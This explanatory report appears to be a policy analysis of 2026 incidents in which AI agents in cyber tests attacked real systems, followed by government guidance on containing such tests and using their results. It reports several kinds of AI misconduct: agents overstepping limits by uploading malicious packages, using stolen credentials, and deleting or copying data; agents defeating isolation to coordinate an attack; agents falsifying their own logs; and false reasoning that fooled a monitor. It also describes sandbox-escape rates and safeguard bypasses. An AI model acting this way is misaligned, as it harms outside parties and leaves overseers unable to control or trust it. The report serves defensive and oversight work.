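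Mythos 5 was again responsible for the case that worried Anthropic most. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that examine new packages in isolation, but one machine leaked login details, which the model used to get into the owner's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

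In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside systems and stopped when it realised they were real, but when Anthropic replayed the run, it usually carried on. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but could not, and then attacked real systems. Anthropic did not discover this until August.

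These incidents did more damage than AISI's, since the models got into real systems and changed or copied what they found.

On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what it had written. One of its experiments shows why. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received from outside systems, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1 per cent during the incident.

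When Anthropic added a line saying that a server was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic later saw the same tendency to carry on in the AISI run.

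False reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and it missed the PyPI incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident involved far more agents. In early July 2026, the company launched tens of thousands of them, running on several models, in tests where their task was to exploit known software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

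OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and these agents started looking for ways to cheat. In the process, they discovered other agents running at the same time and found a way to communicate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some took charge of joint projects and assigned work to others. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

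Hundreds of agents attacked a real company, and they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. They had already found a way to produce the hidden text they had to capture, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it and disqualify them, and they were trying to get round that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented one.

The agents at OpenAI knew that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, whereas Mythos 5 had claimed that its targets were simulated. Correcting that kind of false belief would not have stopped the agents at OpenAI.

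The agents also studied how to falsify their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR checked contained false entries, all on a small scale. This weakens the usual advice to trust an agent's log over its explanations, unless the log is stored where the agent can't alter it.

METR acknowledges that its investigation did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

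### Three types of failure

| Type of failure | Tests | What the testers expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted on purpose | AISI | Agents would use the internet to fetch tools | Agents used it to target outsiders |
| Access left open by mistake | Anthropic | Models would have no internet connection | Models reached and attacked real systems |
| Isolation defeated | OpenAI | Agents would have no contact with one another | Agents worked together to attack Hugging Face |

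Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes the same distinction between the company's own misconfigured tests and AISI's deliberate choice. The type of failure matters because it limits what an incident can show about a model. Mythos 5 did not need to break out of a sandbox in the AISI incident, so the incident is poor evidence of whether it could, and better evidence of how it behaves when there are no technical barriers.

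A model has a partial excuse when access is left open by mistake. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were offline, so at least at first they had some reason to treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise. This excuse weakened as evidence to the contrary built up over runs of 10 to 34 hours.

OpenAI's incident is the only one in which agents overcame a barrier meant to hold them, so it is the most worrying for anyone who plans to rely on isolation. Checking that the internet was off would not have been enough to prevent it. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google, so the problem is not confined to the three organisations discussed here.

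### Did the tests cause the behaviour or reveal it?

The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. On this reading, the testers built attackers, set them hard or impossible tasks and left them able to reach real systems. Some commentators suspected AI companies of staging failures for publicity or to encourage regulation that would hurt their competitors. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, rejects that idea in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and attributes the incidents to poor security.

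Considerable evidence supports the view that the tests were at fault. AISI says its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. Impossible or apparently impossible tasks contributed at both AISI and OpenAI, and AISI's and Anthropic's agents could not have reached anyone without an internet connection.

But faults in the tests cannot explain why models behaved so differently in the same conditions. On AISI's ranges, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned actions, though they had fewer runs than Mythos 5 and may have had fewer faulty instructions. The simulated challenges are a fairer comparison because every model faced the same 100 scenarios, and the rates still ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. A misleading test also cannot explain why a model attacks after being told that its target is real and off limits.

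The tests appear to have given the models the opportunity and much of the pressure to attack, and to have revealed which of them would do so. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's chatbot will attack a stranger. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to conduct a cyber attack, and in August AISI had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. This is less reassuring for a government that uses a model as an opposing force, because it will create the same conditions in which the incidents happened. It will ask the model to attack, probably with its filters off, and set it a target that is hard to reach.

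It is still unknown what in the models' training produced the behaviour. AISI suspects that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions that helped them finish a task, but it lacks the training data to check. Anthropic has the data and found examples of biased reasoning in it. These did not become more frequent as training went on, which is evidence against AISI's explanation but does not rule it out. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that independent investigators try to trace such incidents to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause.

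## Rules for containing an unrestricted model

A government that uses a model as an attacker has to contain it without waiting for developers to find out why some models attack outsiders. The official advice published since July 2026 assumes that a model may try to leave the test, and makes the people who build and approve the test responsible for preventing that.

The Australian guidance fits an unrestricted model most closely. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. It covers tests of models that can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests of models with reduced or disabled safeguards. ASD wrote it mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, and warns them not to rely solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards.

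A month earlier, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) had set out ten practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). According to Hale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), they wrote for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents on long tasks with little supervision, especially agents that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards. On 1 October, AISI described what it had changed in its own tests before resuming most of them.

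None of these measures is compulsory. The American document is voluntary, although *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing these sandboxes. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) says the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers, though the practices it works out with them could later inform formal standards. An official who wants any of these measures to bind the testers has to write them into the approval for the test.

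### Before the test

Threat modelling means working out in advance what could go wrong and who could cause it. ASD asks testers to consider how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. Even tools that look harmless may be dangerous. For example, an agent that can download software from a public website may also be able to post there, and the people who read its posts have not agreed to take part in a government test. Testers should know what the agent could change on each outside system it can reach, and whose work depends on that system.

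The American agencies tell testers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also want testers to map the places where an agent could leave something for a later run to find and the channels agents could use to communicate. They are particularly concerned about channels an agent could use to copy a model's weights or run a model where nobody is monitoring it.

The threat model should include the task itself, because agents in both AISI's and OpenAI's tests strayed furthest from what was allowed when the permitted route was closed or seemed to be. AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it by the intended route. A tester can check the route with little effort by completing it once in exactly the configuration the model will face.

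A named senior person should then approve the test, so that a decision does not stay in force after the reasons for it no longer hold. This happened at AISI, which had accepted open internet access as the default on its cyber ranges and now requires a positive justification for it. An approval should therefore cover one version of one model and lapse when the testers replace that version. It should also record which safeguards are off, what the agent can reach, and who can stop the run.

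The agent needs clear instructions too. The American agencies want these to state the scope of the task and any rules of engagement. This doesn't conflict with ASD's warning about prompts, because testers can write a good rule without relying on the model to follow it. The rule has some effect on the agent's behaviour and settles later arguments about whether the agent had permission.

### Limits on the network and credentials

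The American agencies recommend restricting an agent to an allowlist of approved destinations and routing all its traffic through a monitored gateway. These controls protect people outside the test even if the agent tries to attack them.

An allowlist can still be too broad. If testers permit GitHub because the agents need tools from it, an agent may be able to open an account there and write to strangers. The gateway would have to allow downloads and block everything else, which is hard to guarantee on a site designed for collaboration. It is safer for the testers to download the tools themselves and store copies inside the range.

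In July 2026, the cyber ranges were the only AISI evaluations without fine-grained network controls. In its October account, AISI listed three changes it made before resuming: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs its tests and their environments.

Someone also has to check that the limits work. In the four incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers believed their models were offline. Before each run, testers should try to reach the internet from the agent's own machine and cancel the run if they succeed.

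ASD advises giving agents few permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, so that a password an agent copies or passes on soon stops working. These credentials should not work on real systems, because an agent that finds a password will probably try it elsewhere.

The American agencies add that testers should use infrastructure only once where they can. If testers destroy the machines after each run, the next agent can't find anything its predecessor hid on them. This doesn't remove data stored elsewhere, such as the accounts and files that AISI's agents left on GitHub.

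### Watching the run and stopping it

A live monitor protects against failures nobody predicted. AISI's new monitoring is designed to flag or block out-of-scope actions while the agent is working. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had also called for real-time oversight after the summer's incidents (uktech.news, *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models*, 2026).

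Searching the records afterwards is a poor substitute. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which the models also had internet access. That set contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found nothing else as serious. That result is fairly reassuring, but the search could not help anyone whose systems a model had already entered.

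People can't read that much text, so developers use other models for most of the monitoring. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, Johnson reports. The American agencies are right to advise against relying on AI monitors alone, since Anthropic has already seen one accept a model's false claim that nothing real was at stake. A false claim has no effect on a fixed network rule. It makes sense to use such rules to block actions, use a model to flag suspicious activity, and have a person on duty decide how to respond.

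ASD tells testers to rehearse their emergency shutdown and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop the test. The American agencies also recommend drills, and a written policy that specifies the response to defined events, with automatic enforcement where possible. A drill may reveal that nobody on duty has the password needed to shut the system down. Organisers can also time how long it takes to get from alert to shutdown and compare that with the agent's speed. The FBI has described AI-assisted attacks that gained privileged access in under three hours, so a shutdown that takes until the next morning would be too slow.

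Stopping the model may not stop the attack, because code it has uploaded can still run on somebody else's computer and a password it has sent elsewhere still works. AISI ended the runs, disabled internal access to its most capable models, and needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left. Operators also have to save the logs before they destroy any machines, or they will lose the evidence when single-use infrastructure is deleted.

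### Telling others, and starting again

The last three American practices concern, in order, affected parties, the government and the public. Early notice lets the owner of an affected system change passwords and look for further damage. The agencies also want testers to have a channel for outsiders to report problems. In AISI's case, such a channel would have helped only if people had known whom to contact, which an agent using false names does not reveal. Organisers who do allow internet access could give the main platforms a contact in advance.

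Testers need a definition of what they must report. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits, whether or not an outsider is affected. They define a near miss as an event that was not a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A ministry that discovers an internet connection on its supposedly offline test range has had a near miss, even if the agent never detected the connection.

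The definition fits poorly when someone has made a model hostile on purpose. The agencies treat the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, so they would not consider the model the primary cause. A ministry that trains a model to attack should report every action outside the agreed scope, even though it could argue by the same logic that anything the model attacked was instructed.

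The agencies advise testers to verify and strengthen containment before they resume testing. According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to take part in decisions to pause or resume, after hearing the risks. AISI's pause lasted about two months, during which several of its teams worked on security with the NCSC's support. AISI described the result as a first phase and said more work remained. In August it was also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and arranging an independent review with METR.

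The American recommendations also include using outside reviewers. Critics quoted by Johnson complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend on a few little-known non-profit and research organisations, such as METR, when established incident-response firms are available. A serious incident may justify hiring both kinds of reviewer, because a security firm is better placed to find the open connection and METR to work out why the agent used it.

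### What would have helped in the 2026 incidents

| Measure | AISI's test | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Could have shown that agents would be able to reach real people | Could have prompted a check of the connection | Could have raised the risk of agents working together |
| New approval for each model | Would have forced a fresh decision about internet access | Little, since nobody knew about the connection | Little, since OpenAI had not chosen to let agents communicate |
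| Network limits | Would have blocked most of the attacks | Would have kept models offline, if someone had checked them | Uncertain, because agents overcame a barrier |
| Live monitoring | Could have ended the activity up to three days earlier | Could have caught the attacks during the run | Could have caught the messages between agents |
| Rehearsed shutdown | Little, since AISI acted within an hour of the alert | Little without an alert | Some, given the number of agents |

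Network limits, an old and well-understood technology, would have helped most at AISI and Anthropic. The OpenAI case should worry an official who thinks a good sandbox makes the other measures unnecessary, because OpenAI's agents got past a barrier, and after that only someone watching could have stopped them.

### Why a lower escape rate is not a guarantee

If a model rarely left its sandbox even when it could, testers might be able to relax some of these limits. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases.

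*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, says Siren has 26 kinds of weak sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a login or a simulated internet service. Some tasks sound urgent or ask the model to search for something, but none tells or permits it to leave the sandbox. Anthropic runs the weak sandboxes inside a stronger one, so a model that gets out of a weak one still can't reach anything real. Government testers could copy this arrangement so that one mistake is not enough to expose the public.

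Anthropic counts reaching outside separately from the more serious act of using what is there without a reasonable claim to permission. Claude Mythos 5 did the latter in 25.8 per cent of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 per cent, and the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 in between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent. The newest models still reach outside fairly often, but they seldom use what is there without such a claim. Anthropic isn't sure why they improved, but thinks training on boundaries may have contributed.

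Simple measures reduced the rates further. When the model's standing instructions described the sandbox, stated its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96 per cent, to about 2 per cent or less for the newest models. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on commands before they ran. With all three measures, Yang reports, five models never misused anything outside, and Mythos 5 did so in 0.1 per cent of cases.

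A rate of 2 per cent is still high for a test with many runs. If each run has an independent probability *p* of an escape attempt, the probability of at least one attempt in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* = 0.02, the chance of at least one attempt in the 122 runs of AISI's July test is about 92 per cent. If *p* = 0.001, the chance is still about 11 per cent, and a company that launched 20,000 agents could expect about 20 attempts. A model that behaves well in all of 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 1,000.

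These calculations use Siren's figures and don't predict what will happen in a government test. Anthropic warns against reading the results as real-world odds or treating the measures as a substitute for fixing the sandbox. Siren's scenarios are unusually tempting, which should push its rates up. But its tasks are routine, whereas an opposing force has orders to break into things and may work at a hard target for a day or more. A model might also leave the bait alone because it recognises a test.

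The most effective instruction, to stop and report whenever permission is lacking, is also difficult to carry over to red teaming. An agent that follows it is useless as an attacker, because an attacker's job is to get past refusals. The testers would have to tell the agent which barriers belong to the range, and may be attacked, and which belong to the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 was poor at making this distinction in July. An automatic check on commands has the same problem, since it must approve an attack on one machine and block an identical attack on the machine next to it. It can do that reliably only with a precise list of targets.

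### Realism and isolation

A human attacker can look up newly disclosed flaws online, download tools, rent servers, write to the victim's staff or tamper with software the victim installs. An agent in a sealed range can do none of this against real targets, so it may fail there only because it could not look up a manual.

A test loses little from isolation when the model succeeds anyway. OpenAI's Astra models took over Zero Energy every time without an internet connection, so a connection could not have raised their success rate. Isolation can even make a score more trustworthy, since some models in AISI's earlier tests searched the internet for the solution. A test loses more when the model fails, or when the ministry wants to know whether an attacker could fool its staff or get in through a supplier.

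Testers can replace much of what the agent has lost. They can stock the range with documentation, security tools and copies of public software libraries, build imitation websites, and invent employees who answer email. If the agent asks for something else, a person can fetch it, check it and pass it in. AISI hopes its new network controls will preserve the realism its evaluations need, which suggests it expects some evaluations to keep a limited connection.

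All of these substitutes have drawbacks. A library that contains only the tools needed for the attack gives the agent a hint that no real attacker would get. An imitation internet is small, and a model that notices this may behave differently because it suspects its conduct is being tested or concludes that nothing it does can hurt anyone. GPT-6 Astra recognised fabricated results in most of its simulated runs at AISI. Having a person fetch things is the most realistic option but also the slowest, which is a serious handicap if the purpose is to test how defenders cope with an attack at machine speed.

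For most ministries, the sensible choice is a sealed range, with a human red team testing staff and suppliers separately. The case for a live connection is strong only when the exercise's findings depend on it and a copy wouldn't be enough. Even then, the agent should be limited to read-only access to a few named sites, and someone should monitor it.

The American agencies apply a similar test to attacks on the containment itself. They want testers to use both people and AI systems to try to break their own controls before relying on them. But they would allow an AI system to do this only where an action outside its scope could not harm critical systems. The same rule would work well for any opposing force that runs on a model.

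### Theft and leaks

Containment also has to keep outsiders away from the model and from what the testers learn. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined this before the July incidents. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses a matrix to rate how severe seven categories of security risk are under each of six types of access. Access ranges from sending a model requests to reaching its internal workings, its training data and the computers it runs on.

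The seven risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities without the model itself, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that outlasts the evaluation. Any of them could lead to someone using the model as a weapon. The matrix helps a developer and a tester agree on the least access the test needs. For an attack on a cyber range, that is usually the ability to send requests with the filters off, so the tester never holds the weights and can't lose them.

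An outsider could gain access to the tester's account. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, on the day the model's limited release began. An account with the filters off would be more valuable to such a group. Hurel and colleagues recommend principles that address this risk, such as time limits and access only for people who need it. They also assign each precaution to the developer, the evaluator or both, which makes it harder for each to assume that the other is checking.

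The ratings are expert judgements from workshops and consultations with 39 people, and nobody has measured how often these losses occur. Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators get, supported the project. The study doesn't cover open-weight models or access by government regulators, so a ministry has to adapt it. An open-weight model's weights are already public, so the main thing to protect is the ministry's own material.

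The logs from a red-team exercise can be more sensitive than the model. If a ministry has let an agent attack a faithful copy of its network, the logs show tested ways to break into the real one. When the model runs on a developer's servers, the developer may also hold a copy of the logs. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies' security at about the third level of the research organisation RAND's scale, which is enough to disrupt criminal gangs and insiders but not a well-resourced state. The contract should set how long the developer keeps the logs and who can read them.

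An agent can also learn about the people testing it. In April 2026 AISI reported on OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had run in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The sandbox limited where the agent could go, but the machine it was allowed to use contained clues. Before a test, someone should search the agent's environment for real names, project titles and old files, and remove anything the ministry would not want in a leaked transcript.

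## How results reach the defenders

A ministry has to keep the test transcripts from leaking, but its defenders need them to repair anything. A test improves security only if somebody passes the right part of the transcripts to a person who can act on it.

Results may reach someone at the company that made the model who can repair its safeguards. Governments can also turn results into a tool for detecting misuse, or into national advice for every organisation with a network. Defenders can also skip the simulated attack and use models to look for faults in their own systems. The table gives a well-documented case of each and shows how far anyone checked that the defence had improved.

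| Route | Case | Tested again? | Improvement measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs by the developer | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Yes, over several months | Described, without before-and-after figures |
| New detection tool | Filter for questions about nuclear weapons | Yes, on invented prompts and then in real use | On invented prompts only |
| National guidance | NCSC's advice after Zero Energy | Not yet | Not yet |
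| Direct defensive use | Search of British government code | No published repeat search | Faults counted, but not the reduction in risk |

### Repairs by the developer

Developers can act quickly because they own what they are fixing. In May 2025 AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave AISI, including safeguard prototypes the public had never seen, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

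AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, corrected how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its filters. It also closed gaps in its product settings that had let harmful material through without triggering the moderation system.

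The process therefore included repeat testing, but there is less evidence that the safeguards improved. OpenAI reports that AISI considered them "substantially strengthened". By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, meaning one that works for many different harmful requests. AISI also set off so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account. The number of warnings is a sensible measure, since an attacker who gets banned halfway has failed, but OpenAI gives no figures for it. If AISI had counted the hours and warnings before its first success on both the earliest and the latest version, readers could see how much harder the attack had become.

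In July 2025 the American centre, CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections would stop anyone from exploiting the flaws. With more work it developed an attack that succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the early doubts to OpenAI's engineers instead. A team that discarded every finding it couldn't exploit immediately would have missed this attack. OpenAI does not mention CAISI attacking the product again after the fix.

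Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the filters around Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The British and American testers received several early versions of the filters, along with unprotected models, and could see how the filters scored each request. They found a range of ways to get harmful requests through, both before and after release. Anthropic patched some of these individually, but one attack exposed a more general weakness, so the company restructured its safeguards. Restructuring is more useful than a single patch because attackers can easily vary a blocked method. Anthropic gives no before-and-after figures either, and it was still working on at least one of the findings when it published.

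Both companies had an interest in reporting success. NIST credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" at both, but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University, told CyberScoop that commercial models were getting harder to misuse with each release, though that is one researcher's impression.

Later tests found more weaknesses. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal attacks against the best-defended systems. That spring its specialists also got past GPT-5.5's safeguards. In November investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026).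 These results don't prove that the 2025 repairs failed, because the models, filters and attacks had all changed. But a ministry shouldn't trust a safeguard just because testers were satisfied with an earlier version.

### A filter for questions about nuclear weapons

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, built a detection tool together without either sharing the information it had to protect. NNSA knows which questions would help someone build a bomb but has to keep much of that knowledge classified, while Anthropic knows what people ask Claude but has to protect their privacy.

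NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and wrote it at a level of classification that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, and tested it on hundreds of prompts it had invented based on examples from NNSA. NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

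The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent correctly. From these figures a reader can work out *h*, the share of test prompts that were harmful:

0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962, so *h* ≈ 0.73

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless, so the overall accuracy is a poor guide to real use, where the rate of false alarms matters much more. The test could not measure that rate precisely. If Anthropic used 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 100 would have a 45 per cent chance of flagging none of them.

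A classifier that catches about 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags only about 1% of harmless ones can still overwhelm the people who review its alarms. Suppose 1 in 10,000 real conversations about nuclear subjects is harmful. In a million conversations, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others.

The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. In one respect this is better evidence than the results on invented prompts, because the red-teamers weren't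 writing prompts to test the classifier. But Anthropic gives no numbers for the false alarms or the catches, and neither result shows how well the classifier would detect a patient attacker who disguises their questions.

Other agencies could copy the method whatever its true error rate. An intelligence service that knows how a hostile group works could write a similar list of signs for the people who defend ministries, without revealing how it learned them. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

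### New advice after Zero Energy

Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November 2026. The NCSC published its response, written by Peter Haigh, on 1 December, the same day as AISI's results, so the advice reached the public less than three weeks after the test ended. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in frontier models has changed the risk for every organisation.

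According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, so organisations may have to reconsider risks they once accepted as manageable. The NCSC also gives technical teams three priorities, in order.

The NCSC wants defenders to begin with the systems connected to the internet and disconnect any that don't need to be. For the rest, it wants them to ask whether they know what is exposed and whether they can maintain it fast enough, detect suspicious activity, and isolate and recover it. It suggests putting many of these systems behind identity checks or a corporate VPN (a private connection for staff). It also wants patches installed within hours rather than days.

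Old systems come next. If an internet-facing one can't be scanned, patched or monitored, its owner should plan to replace or remove it, and until then should assume an attacker may already be inside.

The third priority is the rest of the network. Organisations should use passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key, and require a second proof of identity where passkeys aren't possible. They should also keep tested backups, rehearse their response to an incident and remove unsupported software.

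The NCSC acknowledges that its advice is not new. Zero Energy made the advice more urgent, but it is weak evidence for the first two priorities. The models accidentally got a head start, so the test could not show whether a smaller internet edge would have kept them out. The simulated company also had no "legacy clutter", as Zorz puts it. The advice is still sound, because most attackers have to get in without a head start, and old systems are often the easiest way in.

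The range results apply more directly to response times. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if someone acts on the alarm. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took little more than five hours, so an attack of that length could start after staff go home and finish before they return.

The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, another set of security standards. It also expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027, so a ministry that waits until the new financial year in April to pay for repairs may have little time left.

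Nobody has yet had time to measure the advice's effect, and the NCSC will find that hard because it doesn't run most of the networks concerned. KBY Technologies suggests tracking the time between a patch's release and its installation on internet-facing systems. Departments could report that figure monthly. AISI could check another part of the advice by running the same models on Zero Energy with trained defenders on duty.

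### Searching government code

*UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, June 2026) reports the results of a trial in which British officials used frontier models to look for weaknesses in the government's own software. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ran weekly sessions for nine government organisations over a month. The teams scanned code the government had already published.

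The models read source code and suggested where it might be vulnerable. Nobody played an enemy or tried to get past a security team, so the results can't show whether a department would notice an intruder. But the teams found real faults in real systems, which a test on an invented network cannot do.

The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in usage charges, or about £32 each before staff time. Some were critical and could have let outsiders bypass a login, see private data or run their own commands. In one case, an outsider could have taken over part of the automated system that handles changes to the code of an important digital service. Departments fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. They already knew about some of the findings and had other protections in place.

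The trial also produced some evidence about method. One team used a chain of AI agents that challenged each other's conclusions, and a person then checked every line. Another ran traditional scanners first, then asked models whether the small faults could combine into a serious attack. The government concluded that structuring the work in such ways mattered more than the choice of model, since many frontier and near-frontier models scanned code about equally well. A department that wants this kind of search therefore has little reason to wait for an unrestricted frontier model.

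The government reports no second scan of the repaired code and does not say how many less serious faults remain. The total number of faults found is a poor measure of security because it grows as more people look. The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) and iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026) report about 1,300 across 18 departments by December. The later searches may have been broader or better, so the figure doesn't show that government code had become more dangerous. The number of serious faults still open after 30 days would be more useful to a minister. A second team could also scan the repaired code without seeing the first team's results.

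### Where results get lost

Agents in the British trial produced possible faults much faster than people could check them. The government warned that poor review moves the work onto already stretched security teams, and conceded that "finding isn't the same as fixing". Those teams have many other repairs to make. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month.

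A finding with no owner can go unrepaired indefinitely. To prevent this, European bank tests require a responsible person and a deadline for each repair, and a government could make this a condition of approving its own tests. Faults are hardest to assign when they arise from how two services interact, since each service looks safe on its own. The models in the British trial were good at tracing such faults, which traditional scanners miss, so departments should expect to see more of them. Someone senior enough to instruct the teams running both services has to be responsible for the repair.

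Even when someone is responsible for acting on a finding, it may not identify anything to fix. AISI says it works with developers to help governments understand AI's risks and to help companies make their systems more secure. A score is useful for the first purpose. Knowing that a model took over Zero Energy every time may persuade a minister to spend more on security, but a network administrator can't tell from a success rate what to fix. The administrator needs to know the route the model took, the earliest point at which someone could have stopped it, and the change that would have closed the route.

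A specific fault stays relevant until someone fixes it, but a finding that a network withstood an attack can become outdated when the next model comes out. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitted that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Organisers should put an expiry date on any reassuring result. Six months is a reasonable limit, since open-weight models need about that long to catch up, but the result should expire sooner if a stronger closed model comes out.

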